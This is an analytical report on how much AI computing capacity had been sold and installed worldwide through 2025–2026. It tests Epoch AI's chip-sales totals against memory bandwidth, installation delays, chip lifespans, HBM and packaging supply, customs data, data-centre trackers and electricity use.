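The January records contain about 1.5 million H20s, which provide 9 percent of the world's memory bandwidth but only 1 percent of its computing capacity. IFP estimated nearly the same number, 1.46 million, by adding a SemiAnalysis estimate of 1 million for 2024 to an estimate for 2025 based on $5.25 billion in sales at $11,500 per chip. The two counts aren't fully independent, since both use Nvidia's 2025 revenue, but their agreement makes a large error in the H20's contribution less likely.

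By contrast, the about 2.3 million Google TPU v6e chips in the same records provide 12 percent of computing capacity but only 5 percent of bandwidth. They are the main reason Google's share of the total is lower by bandwidth (12 percent) than by computing capacity (17 percent).

These ratios allow a quick check of the published total. Dividing 70 million TB/s by the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 gives 3.5 TB/s per H100e, close to the H100's 3.35. But the 20 million includes chips from the end of 2025 that the bandwidth total seems to leave out. The January records are a better match. They add up to 18.1 million H100e, which gives about 3.9 TB/s per H100e. H20s account for most of the difference between this figure and the H100's. The check would reveal a large mistake in one total, such as counting a group of chips twice, but not an error in chip numbers that affects both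 totals.

### Has bandwidth outgrown compute?

Epoch AI fitted its January estimate of compute growth, 3.3× a year, to the capacity sold in each quarter. Its bandwidth estimate, 4.1× a year, almost certainly comes from a fit to the running total. The table shows the results of running the same log-linear regression on both quantities. The first three rows use the January records unchanged. The last uses the corrected Trainium2 count and an estimate for the full last quarter of 2025.

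| Data in the fit | Bandwidth growth per year | Compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Running total, 2022–2025 | 4.1× | 4.8× |
| Quarterly sales, complete quarters only | 3.3× | 3.9× |
| Quarterly sales, including incomplete quarters | 2.9× | 3.4× |
| Quarterly sales, 2024–2025 only | 2.0× | 2.6× |

Only the running total reproduces Epoch AI's 4.1×. The running total gives higher rates partly because it starts from zero. Comparing the published 4.1× for bandwidth with the published 3.3× for compute is therefore misleading. Compute grew faster than bandwidth in every row of the table.

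The last row is the best guide to recent growth. It shows the bandwidth sold each quarter doubling every 12 months, whereas You and a colleague found that computing capacity doubles every 9 months.

Bandwidth grew faster than compute in one year, 2024. For Nvidia and Google, the only designers with records for both 2023 and 2024, the total bandwidth of chips sold grew 3.7×, while their total computing capacity grew 3.1×. The H20 explains the difference, since without it both grew about 3×.

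That reversed in 2025, when H20 sales collapsed and Blackwell replaced Hopper. Annual sales of bandwidth almost doubled, to about 45 million TB/s, while sales of computing capacity grew 2.7×. The running total of bandwidth grew about 2.5×, while Epoch AI found that the total for compute tripled. Chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 averaged 4.7 TB/s per H100e, and those sold a year later averaged 3.1.

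New chips have mostly improved arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth. A B300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H200 but only 1.7 times the bandwidth. Google's TPU v6e has almost five times the arithmetic speed of the v5e but only twice the bandwidth. IFP calculates that an H200 provides about as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300 but only 70 percent of the 8-bit operations per dollar.

Epoch AI's autumn 2026 chip research doesn't include a new bandwidth total, but a rough one can be calculated from estimated sales. Companies sold an estimated 22 million more H100e in the first nine months of the year. If those chips averaged 3.2 TB/s per H100e, like the B300 and the TPU v7, they added about 70 million TB/s, bringing the total to about 145 million TB/s by the end of September 2026. This estimate is less certain than the one for 2025 because both the amount of computing capacity and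 the mix of chips are assumptions.

### Memory capacity and links between chips

Memory capacity, the amount of data a chip can hold, doesn't always rise with bandwidth. A B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory than a B200 but the same 8 TB/s of bandwidth, so each adds the same amount to the bandwidth total. The split between H100s and H200s would affect a capacity total more than it affects the bandwidth total, because an H200 has 76 percent more capacity than an H100 but only 43 percent more bandwidth.

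Memory capacity limits how many users a chip can serve at once. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion weights, which take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. On an H100, that leaves 10 gigabytes for the key-value cache, the working data that a model keeps for each conversation. An H200 has 71 gigabytes left, enough for about seven times as many conversations of the same length. IFP reports that the H200's throughput on this model is double the H100's, a larger gain than its extra bandwidth could provide. The extra space lets the chip process more requests together, so it serves more users each time it reads the weights.

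*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that this limit is especially important for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. Analyses of chip performance usually assume that either arithmetic or memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. But a chip that runs out of memory can underuse both, because it has no room for more work. According to the paper, the speed of the links between chips is the next bottleneck after memory.

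This helps explain why Epoch AI now also uses a broader measure. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Li used this index to estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit operations.

Better links between chips are a more likely cause of the gap than faster growth in total memory bandwidth, since bandwidth was growing more slowly than compute in the 2025 data. In Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, fast links connect 72 chips, compared with 8 in an H200 server. In Nvidia's own tests, which IFP cites, H200s used their arithmetic units 3.5 times less effectively when a large model ran on up to 64 poorly connected chips instead of 8. Adding up the bandwidth of individual chips misses this effect, because 72 B200s have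 the same total bandwidth whether they share one rack or sit in nine separate servers.

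## How much of what was sold is installed and working?

Probably 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that date. Most of the rest were on their way into data centres, and owners had retired only a small share. The range is wide because nobody has counted the running chips, so researchers have to assume how long a chip takes to go from sale to use.

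### From a sale to a running chip

Many of Nvidia's chips go first to a server maker, which builds them into a server or rack, tests it and ships it to the data centre's owner. The owner must then connect it to power, cooling and the network before using it. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia may record revenue before the cloud company takes delivery, so a count based on revenue can include chips still at a server maker.

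The other designers' figures describe different stages of this process, as Epoch AI's documentation makes clear:

| Designer | What the estimate counts | Where the chips may be |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | Chips in recorded revenue | At a server maker, in transit or in a data centre |
| Google | TPUs manufactured by Broadcom | Not yet installed |
| Amazon | Trainium2s that Amazon called "landed" | Delivered or already running |
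| Huawei | Analysts' estimates, some of production and some of shipments | Possibly still at Huawei |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from the annual report | With customers |

The delay between when a chip is counted and when it starts running is therefore probably longer for Nvidia chips than for Trainium2 chips. Nvidia's delay affects the total most because its chips make up two-thirds of the capacity sold.

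### What a delay does to the total

Satellite images and permits can show which data centres are operating, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity. To estimate the whole running stock, Epoch AI assumes that every chip takes equally long to start work:

capacity running today = capacity sold up to one delay ago

The table shows the results of applying this to the corrected sales records, in millions of H100e. Epoch AI published the first three totals as 20, 16 and 12 million.

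| Assumed delay | Running at the end of 2025 | Share of all capacity sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 100% |
| One quarter | 16.0 | 78% |
| Two quarters | 12.3 | 60% |
| One year | 6.8 | 33% |
| Two years | 1.6 | 8% |

A six-month delay removes 40 percent of the total because companies sold so much of it in the second half of 2025. If sales then stayed at 4.5 million H100e a quarter from 2026 to 2028, the same delay would remove only 12 percent of the total at the end of 2028 (9 million of 74.5 million H100e).

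A constant delay has little effect on the growth rate because it mostly moves the whole curve a few months later, but a lengthening delay slows growth. If sales kept growing 2.5× a year in 2026, a one-quarter delay would put the running stock at about 33 million H100e at the end of September, 2.7 times as much as a year earlier. If the delay had grown from one quarter to two over that year, the running stock would be about 26 million with the same sales, only 2.1 times as much as a year earlier.

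### How long is the delay?

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, has given the most specific figures for installation time. In May 2025 it said about three months passed between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it said this happened "within weeks". Both figures leave out the time the chips spent at a server maker, so the full delay from Nvidia's sale could still have been a quarter or more. Other buyers may be slower, because CoreWeave specialises in this work.

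Amazon's managers have said that it typically buys servers "a few months" before a data centre opens (Bryant, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, 2026). Its Trainium2 chips allow a rough check. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 1.03 million were running at two sites at the end of 2025, and Amazon's total deliveries had reached that number around mid-September. That implies a delay of about three and a half months between delivery and operation, or less if more Trainium2s were running elsewhere. The estimate is weak because the delivery dates and site counts are both uncertain. But a delay of a year looks far too long for this chip, since Amazon had received only about 300,000 by the end of 2024.

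An older Epoch AI study of Nvidia's chips assumed a delay of three months, based on "loose priors", and also tested delays of one and six months. Across these delays, estimated capacity in early 2025 ranged from 3 to 5 million H100e, while growth stayed at 2.3× to 2.4× a year.

### Chips waiting for power in 2026

By autumn 2026 there were several reports of chips arriving before data centres could use them. Bryant quotes Morgan Stanley analysts, who wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". According to the research firm Currence, half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 had not started construction by October. Those sites may not have been due to open in 2026, so the figure is better evidence about future delays than about chips already sold.

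The most detailed evidence is about Amazon. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails that Business Insider obtained. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that. It was storing some of them in warehouses because certain US sites lacked the power to run them. One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast for when the racks would be installed. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice".

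These amounts are large for one company but small compared with the world's total. HSBC estimated that a GB300 rack sells for about $3 million, and Apple reportedly paid up to $4 million for one. At those prices, $8 billion for August and September would buy 2,000 to 2,700 racks, or 360,000 to 480,000 H100e. Even if Amazon had installed none of them by the end of September, they would be about 1 percent of the estimated 42 million H100e sold by then. Five companies with backlogs of that size would hold about 5 percent.

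According to the emails, Amazon used to take ownership of a finished rack when it reached the data centre, but now does so earlier. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* explains that suppliers used to bear the cost of equipment in transit. Some racks in Amazon's warehouses might therefore have waited at a supplier under the old arrangement. In that case, Amazon's inventory would rise without any increase in the time between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use.

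卜, in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, gives a much larger figure of nearly $350 billion for assets that AI companies own but have not yet put into service. Much of that money is probably in unfinished buildings and electrical equipment, so the figure can't be converted into a number of idle chips. If it were all chips, it would be about 20 million H100e at the B300's 2025 price, nearly as much as the estimated sales for the first nine months of 2026.

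*Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) argues that the problem is far worse and that buyers take years to install Nvidia's chips. Zitron and The Guardian reported that Microsoft had about 2.2 million GPUs, and Zitron calculated that they represented about 2 gigawatts of capacity. Bloomberg also put Microsoft's AI-specific capacity at about 2 gigawatts, out of a total of 12. Zitron also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on chips "sitting in inventory".

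This evidence suggests there is a backlog, but not that delays typically last years. Working out how many chips Microsoft had waiting requires knowing how many it had bought, and Zitron couldn't establish whether the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI. A two-year delay would also mean that only 1.6 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. Delays may have grown since then, but the available reports don't show by how much.

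Installed chips don't always run at full power either. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A chip that is waiting for data also draws less power, so the unused 20 to 40 percent can't be read as the share of chips that are switched off.

### How long do chips last?

Epoch AI's documentation puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. Its sales totals ignore failures, but the older Nvidia study subtracted them, using two very different sets of data:

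- Researchers followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in a cluster called Titan for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per chip.
- Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. That is one failure per chip every 9 years (16,384 × 54 ÷ 268 ≈ 3,300 days).

Many of these failures may have been repairable, so chips probably last longer than these averages suggest. Epoch AI assumed that lifespans follow a bell curve with an average of five years, chosen as roughly the geometric mean of three and nine, and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Changing the average to three years lowered estimated capacity in early 2025 from about 4 million H100e to about 3 million. Both totals are rounded, so the reduction could be well above or below a quarter. Growth was 2.3× a year with either lifespan.

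The effect on the newer sales total is smaller because so many of the chips are new. With the same bell curve, failures would have removed about 1 percent of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 if chips last five years on average, or about 10 percent if they last three.

Bryant reports that the research firm BloombergNEF has suggested that owners short of power could remove old chips to make room for Nvidia's latest, which do more computing with the same electricity. New chips would then replace running capacity instead of only adding to it.

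So far there is more evidence of owners keeping old chips. According to Goedecke, Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, even though Nvidia began making that chip in 2020. Amazon could still have replaced failed chips inside those servers. Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at "100% utilization", which shows that some chips last that long but not how many. 龙 quotes a Goldman Sachs trader who wrote in October 2026 that even A100s were earning considerable rents. Those rents partly reflect a shortage of chips with electricity to run them, so they could fall if the shortage ended.

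A company's accounts also depend on how long it expects to use its chips, because a depreciation schedule spreads each chip's cost over those years. A B300 bought for $43,200 costs $14,400 a year over three years but $7,200 a year over six, so a longer assumed life raises reported profit in the early years. The schedule is the company's forecast, and a chip can stop working before it ends or keep working long afterwards.

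### Why growth hides retirement

Suppose sales have grown g times a year for a long time and every chip lasts exactly L years. The total sold L years ago was then 1 ÷ g^L of today's total, and all of that capacity has since been retired:

share of capacity retired = 1 ÷ g^L

If the total compute sold grows 2.5× a year, retired chips account for 6.4 percent of it when chips last three years and 0.4 percent when they last six. Doubling the lifespan from three years to six therefore adds only about 6 percent to the running stock. Epoch AI used the same reasoning for second-hand chips. At 2.3× growth a year, chips more than three years old make up about a twelfth of the total.

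Chips more than three years old actually accounted for even less at the end of 2025, only 0.28 million H100e, or 1.4 percent of the total. Retiring them all would have reduced memory bandwidth slightly more, by roughly 2 percent, because most were A100s, which have a lot of bandwidth for their arithmetic speed.

The sales total also leaves out chips sold before 2022, which can make it lower than the capacity in use. The older study estimated that about 0.4 million H100e of Nvidia chips were running in early 2022. If most of them still work, the total leaves out more working capacity than it wrongly includes.

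Retirement would matter much more if sales stopped growing. The table shows the share of all capacity sold since 2022 that owners would have retired by the end of 2030. In the second row, sales stay at 4.5 million H100e a quarter, their level in late 2025.

| Sales after 2025 | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5× a year | 6% | 0.3% |
| Stay flat | 51% | 6% |

If annual sales stay flat, the running stock settles at annual sales multiplied by chip lifespan. At 18 million H100e a year, the stock would be 54 million H100e if chips last three years and 108 million if they last six.

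## Do component supplies, customs records and data centres support the totals?

Physical evidence broadly supports the sales-based totals. The 2025 count fits the supply of memory and packaging well enough that it is unlikely to be off by more than about 25 percent in either direction. Data-centre surveys set a much looser minimum, and customs and electricity data are too coarse to test the world total closely. Most of these checks also use some of Epoch AI's own sales estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

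### Memory, packaging and wafers

Chip designers can't ship more chips than their suppliers can provide parts for. Epoch AI therefore compares its sales estimates with the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), of CoWoS (TSMC's advanced packaging) and of silicon wafers from the most advanced production lines. The comparison covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

It starts from the number of chips sold each quarter and moves them back 8 to 10 weeks, since factories use the parts before the designer sells the chip. It then adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, and multiplies by the parts in each chip. For memory,

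memory used = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The packaging yield is the share of finished packages that work. A failed package wastes the memory inside it. Producing one million B300s, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, would take about $4.8 billion of memory at $15 per gigabyte and a 90 percent yield.

The supply figures come from other sources. The memory maker Micron put the whole HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Analysts reported that TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily in between, TSMC could have packaged about 645,000 wafers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the silicon supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each production line by an estimated price per wafer.

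By this calculation, the four designers used about 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 10 percent of the advanced silicon wafers. Wafer supply is a weak test of the totals, because the designers could have made several times as many chips without running out. HBM and packaging set much tighter limits. If the true number of chips were 11 percent higher, with the same mix, the designers would have needed all the HBM on the market. They would have needed all the packaging capacity if the number were 7 to 23 percent higher, depending on which end of the analysts' capacity range is right.

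An overcount would leave many parts unaccounted for. If Epoch AI's count were 30 percent too high, the four designers would have used only about 69 percent of the HBM and 67 percent of the packaging. Other buyers would have had to buy about $11 billion of HBM in a year when US rules restricted sales to China and two of the three main suppliers had sold out. A wrong HBM price could hide an overcount in the HBM comparison, but the packaging comparison doesn't depend on that price.

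TSMC's chief executive said repeatedly that CoWoS packaging was "sold out through 2025 and into 2026", but Epoch AI calculates that the four designers used only 83 to 86 percent of it from the second quarter of 2025 onwards. Epoch AI attributes the remainder to some mix of other designers, unused capacity, stocks held by suppliers and errors in its own estimates. In its simulations, the four designers' demand for packaging almost never exceeded the year's supply, while their demand for HBM did so about 5 percent of the time.

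Memory supply was sufficient for the roughly 460,000 extra Blackwell chips that Nvidia's disclosure implies. At 192 gigabytes each, and with the price and yield from the example above, they would need about $1.5 billion of HBM. About $3.5 billion of the 2025 HBM market is unaccounted for, although designers outside the comparison must have bought some of it.

The unexplained share was largest in the last quarter of 2024, when more than a third of the HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, went to unknown buyers. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung exported about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese companies that December, just before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, at least half of the unexplained amount.

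Those stacks also help check the disputed count of Huawei's chips. A 910B uses four stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 1.75 million of them. Even if the faster 910C needs eight, the stockpile would cover the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI counts for 2025. The memory supply is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's count but doesn't confirm it.

Unsold chips provide a check on the estimated production cost. When the US blocked H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that by the estimated production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as outside reports. These chips used memory and packaging but never appeared in Nvidia's sales, so a count of the parts used has to include them.

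A large error about one company can still go unnoticed in this comparison. Epoch AI originally counted 1.1 million too many Trainium2s. Assigning all the extra chips to 2025 would have nearly doubled Amazon's share of that year's HBM, from 6 percent to 11 or 12, but the four designers together would still have used only about 95 percent of the supply.

It also cannot confirm the conversion to H100e, because a B200 and a B300 both count as 2.5 H100e even though the B300 has 50 percent more memory. The same amount of memory could therefore have gone into quite different amounts of computing capacity.

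The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew 1.9-fold in 2025, according to Micron's figures, and the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips sold that year also almost doubled. The market figures are useful evidence of bandwidth growth because they don't depend on Epoch AI's chip counts, but they are only approximate, since the market's value depends on gigabytes and prices rather than speed.

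### What customs records can show

Most AI chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released on 27 October 2026, uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where they end up. It estimates that 72 percent of the computing capacity since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

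Customs offices record the value of broad categories of goods, so turning their records into chip counts takes several assumptions. World Trade Atlas, a site that charts trade statistics, warns that the codes it uses cover all processors and assembled computers and can't isolate AI accelerators. An estimator has to assume what share of the value comes from AI servers, then divide by the value per chip.

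The second step is sensitive to the assumed price per chip. Tom's Hardware reports that a typical AI server contains eight accelerators at about $50,000 each. At that price, $1 billion of server imports would contain 20,000 chips, compared with about 27,000 at Epoch AI's price of $37,200 for a B200. If a quarter of the imports by value were ordinary computers, both numbers would fall by a quarter.

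The route a chip takes also affects customs totals. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build most AI servers, some of them in Mexico. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports that Taiwan supplied 36 percent of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 percent. A chip that travels from Taiwan to a Mexican factory and then to Texas appears in two countries' import records, so adding up every country's imports would count it twice. As these companies expand their US factories, more chips will arrive as parts rather than in finished servers, under a different customs code and at a lower value.

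Two customs offices can also record very different values for the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on Malaysia's records would miss more than 80 percent of the trade that China recorded.

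Smuggling changes the national shares but not the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes sales of the chips that smugglers later move. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The sales records allow a rough check on China's share. Huawei and Cambricon had sold about 0.75 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's 1.5 million H20s add 0.2 million. Together they make up about 5 percent of the 20.5 million H100e sold worldwide. If the 450,000 smuggled chips were each equivalent to 1 to 2.5 H100e, they would raise China's share to 7 to 10 percent. Nvidia also sold other chips to China before the H20. The customs-based figure of about 10 percent is therefore plausible,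 although it may also cover part of 2026.

This evidence barely tests the world total, because shares of 72 and 10 percent would be the same whether the world had 15 million or 25 million H100e. Customs records could in principle provide a total, but chips that stay in the country where they are assembled are never recorded as imports. An estimator would have to add those from production data, as Epoch AI does for China.

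### Counting chips at data centres

Researchers can also estimate the totals from data centres. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of which machines developers had used to train notable models. For each system they looked for the number and type of chips, the owner, the location and the starting date.

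The dataset includes only systems on a single campus that, when they began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. The leader in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, so a new system then needed roughly 2,000 similar chips to qualify. Many large clusters are missing because their owners never described them in public. For example, the dataset has few of Google's TPUs.

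Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They got this figure by comparing their total with estimates of chip production and sales. The percentage can't be used to check those estimates, because doubling the sales total would just halve the percentage.

The dataset is more useful for checking where the chips are. The United States accounted for about 75 percent of the dataset's total performance and China for 15 percent, not far from the customs-based shares. But the two estimates cover different periods, and China's share in this dataset depends heavily on which owners publish details.

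Epoch AI's newer tracker, which uses satellite images and permits, relies less on announcements and includes sites under construction. In July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). By mid-September the tracker covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of deployed capacity. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses the same data, showed 96 sites on 18 November, 76 of them operating.

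The July figures don't fit together well. If 12 million H100e were 27 percent of the total, the world would have had about 44 million. But if sales kept growing 2.5× a year, only about 33 million had been sold by the end of June. The 12 million may include capacity still under construction, while the 27 percent covers only what was running.

The tracker's coverage rose by more than half in two months, mainly because Epoch AI expanded its research. The number of chips in such a dataset can therefore grow much faster than the number in the world, so it is a poor measure of global growth.

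Counting the chips in known data centres gives a minimum for the true total, because the count leaves out any site researchers haven't found. If known sites really hold 44 percent of the estimated total, the estimate is at most about 2.3 times the true total. The count doesn't set a maximum, since undiscovered sites could hold any number of chips. The minimum is closer to the true total for a chip that is concentrated in a few places, as Trainium2 probably was.

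The floor is uncertain as well, because satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment but not the chips inside. Suppose a site can draw one gigawatt and needs twice its chips' rated power. It could hold about 714,000 H100e if it were filled with H100s, which are rated at 700 watts. If it were filled with B300s, which are rated at 1,400 watts, it would have half as many chips but hold about 893,000 H100e. Mistaking B300s for H100s would therefore understate the site's capacity by a fifth, and the reverse mistake would overstate it by a quarter.

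### Electricity

Every running chip uses electricity, so a large overcount should eventually conflict with power data. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips of each type by their thermal design power, roughly the most each can draw continuously. A whole data centre needs about twice that, because its servers, networking and cooling also use power. Epoch AI calculated that the more than 15 million H100e in the launch total had a rated draw of more than 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. Data centres running all of them would have needed more than 20 gigawatts.

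Actual consumption was lower. The 12 to 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025 would have needed 16 to 21 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the same rated power per H100e. If sites used 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, they drew about 10 to 17 gigawatts. The US share, at 72 percent, would be 7 to 12 gigawatts.

AIAIAI.FYI quotes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that all US data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023. The laboratory projected that this would rise to between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the 2023 share is an average of about 20 gigawatts. The 2028 share would average 31 to 55 gigawatts even if total US consumption doesn't grow.

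That is an increase of 11 to 35 gigawatts in five years. If the growth were even, the increase would be about 4 to 14 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The AI estimate of 7 to 12 gigawatts fits within that range, but so would a total one-third smaller. The laboratory's report also dates from December 2024, before companies had sold most of these chips, so its figure for 2025 and later is a forecast.

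In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI computing worldwide was drawing "tens of gigawatts" of power, comparable to New York state. This estimate matches the growth in chip sales since 2025, but it is too broad to reveal even a 50 percent error in the chip totals, and Epoch AI also produced those totals.

### Estimates from outside Epoch AI

Analysts at banks and research firms estimate how much packaging each chip designer uses, and these figures are closer to an independent count. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with those of JP Morgan and Global Semi Research, in thousands of CoWoS wafers.

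| Designer and year | Epoch AI | Outside estimate | Epoch AI's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187 | 192 (JP Morgan) | −3% |
| AMD, 2024 | 49 | 45 (JP Morgan) | +9% |
| AMD, 2025 | 55 | 52 (JP Morgan) | +6% |
| Google, 2024 | 51 | 70 (JP Morgan) | −27% |
| Google, 2025 | 81 | 96 (JP Morgan) | −16% |
| Google, 2025 | 81 | 80 (Global Semi Research) | +1% |

The Nvidia result matters most because Nvidia sells most of the capacity. The large differences for Google probably arise because, as Epoch AI points out, JP Morgan's figures cover everything Broadcom packages, which may include custom chips for Meta. If everything Broadcom packaged were TPUs, Google's 2024 capacity would be 37 percent higher. The increase would be about 270,000 H100e, or 5 percent of all the capacity sold that year.

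TrendForce's estimates of who bought the HBM in 2025 are also close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce gives Nvidia 68 percent of the market by value (Epoch AI gives 69), AMD 10 percent (7), Google 9 percent (8) and Amazon 8 percent (6). The gap for Amazon is proportionally large. Epoch AI doesn't count memory stockpiled by Google, Amazon or their suppliers, so it probably underestimates how much both companies used, but more memory in storage wouldn't mean that more chips were sold.

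Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer shipments in 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Epoch AI suggests its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be too low. This has little effect on the comparison with chip sales because AI chips use so few of these wafers.

These analysts' estimates are not fully independent of the sales totals. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's work for Huawei's chip numbers and Nvidia's rack prices, and TrendForce's reports for the split between H100s and H200s. Analysts may also talk to the same suppliers and read one another's reports. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how much its packaging figures rely on sources Epoch AI also used.

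Some figures that look like separate confirmation come directly from Epoch AI. A Federal Reserve (2026) note on AI infrastructure uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the sales totals among companies, so any error in the totals carries over to the companies' shares. A government report or company ranking that draws on these data adds no new evidence when it agrees with the sales database.

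A full count of data centres would be a better test of the total. SemiAnalysis sells access to a data-centre model, but Pilz and colleagues note that it isn't available for public analysis and focuses on present-day systems rather than past trends.

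## What has driven the growth, and what could slow it?

There are two ways to break down the computing capacity sold in any period:

capacity sold = number of chips × capacity per chip

capacity sold = spending on chips × capacity per dollar

Since 2023, the main source of growth has shifted from more chips and more spending to faster chips that provide more capacity per dollar. The number of chips matters to factories because each one needs memory and packaging, while spending matters to the buyers who have to finance it.

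### More chips or faster chips

According to You, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their total capacity doubled to 2 million H100e, so capacity per chip rose by a factor of about 1.2 (2 ÷ 1.65), and most of the growth came from shipping more chips.

The average TPU rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. That is more than the 2.3 of a TPU v7, so some of the shipments may already have been the newer and faster v8i. The published figures are rounded, though, and v7s alone could nearly explain them.

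The balance between growth in the number of chips sold and growth in capacity per chip can change sharply from one year to the next. According to Epoch AI's January 2026 records, Nvidia and Google together sold 2.5 times as many chips in the third quarter of 2024 as a year earlier, but capacity per chip rose only 5 percent. Nvidia was mainly selling more H100s, and the slow H20s it sold to China lowered the average. Without the H20s, capacity per chip would have risen about 20 percent.

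Over the following year, the number of chips from all designers rose by only about a fifth, while capacity per chip rose about 2.4 times. Blackwell was replacing Hopper, and Google had switched from the TPU v5e to the much faster v6e.

### What a dollar buys

The five largest hyperscalers' capital spending (what they pay for buildings and equipment) has grown about 70 percent a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives a rough growth estimate of 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2× a year, less than the measured 2.5×.

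The 30 percent figure was too low for 2024 and 2025. Capital spending is an imperfect substitute for chip spending, because it also covers land, buildings and power equipment and leaves out every other buyer. But a trend line through the quarterly chip spending in a dataset from Epoch AI also gives growth of about 1.7× a year for those years.

The dataset gives the average performance per dollar of all the chips sold in each quarter:

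performance per dollar = total performance of the chips sold ÷ total spent on them

Across 24 chips, inflation-adjusted performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66 percent. Without the inflation adjustment, it rose 45 percent a year. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced earlier ones.

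These figures can't be combined directly with H100e totals, because the two measure performance differently. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Its performance-per-dollar figures imply that a B300 has about 1.5 times the performance of a B200, but both count as 2.5 H100e. This is probably because the B300 is about 50 percent faster at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8-bit.

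The table corrects for this by reducing the B300's performance per dollar by a third. Spending is in constant 2025 dollars.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1× | 1.63× |
| 8-bit capacity per dollar | 1.23× | 1.68× |
| Capacity sold | 3.8× | 2.7× |

With the correction, the dataset gives 13.7 million H100e for 2025, the same as the sales total. Both use the same chip counts, so the match confirms only the conversion to H100e. Part of the 2024 increase in spending comes from adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei to the count that year.

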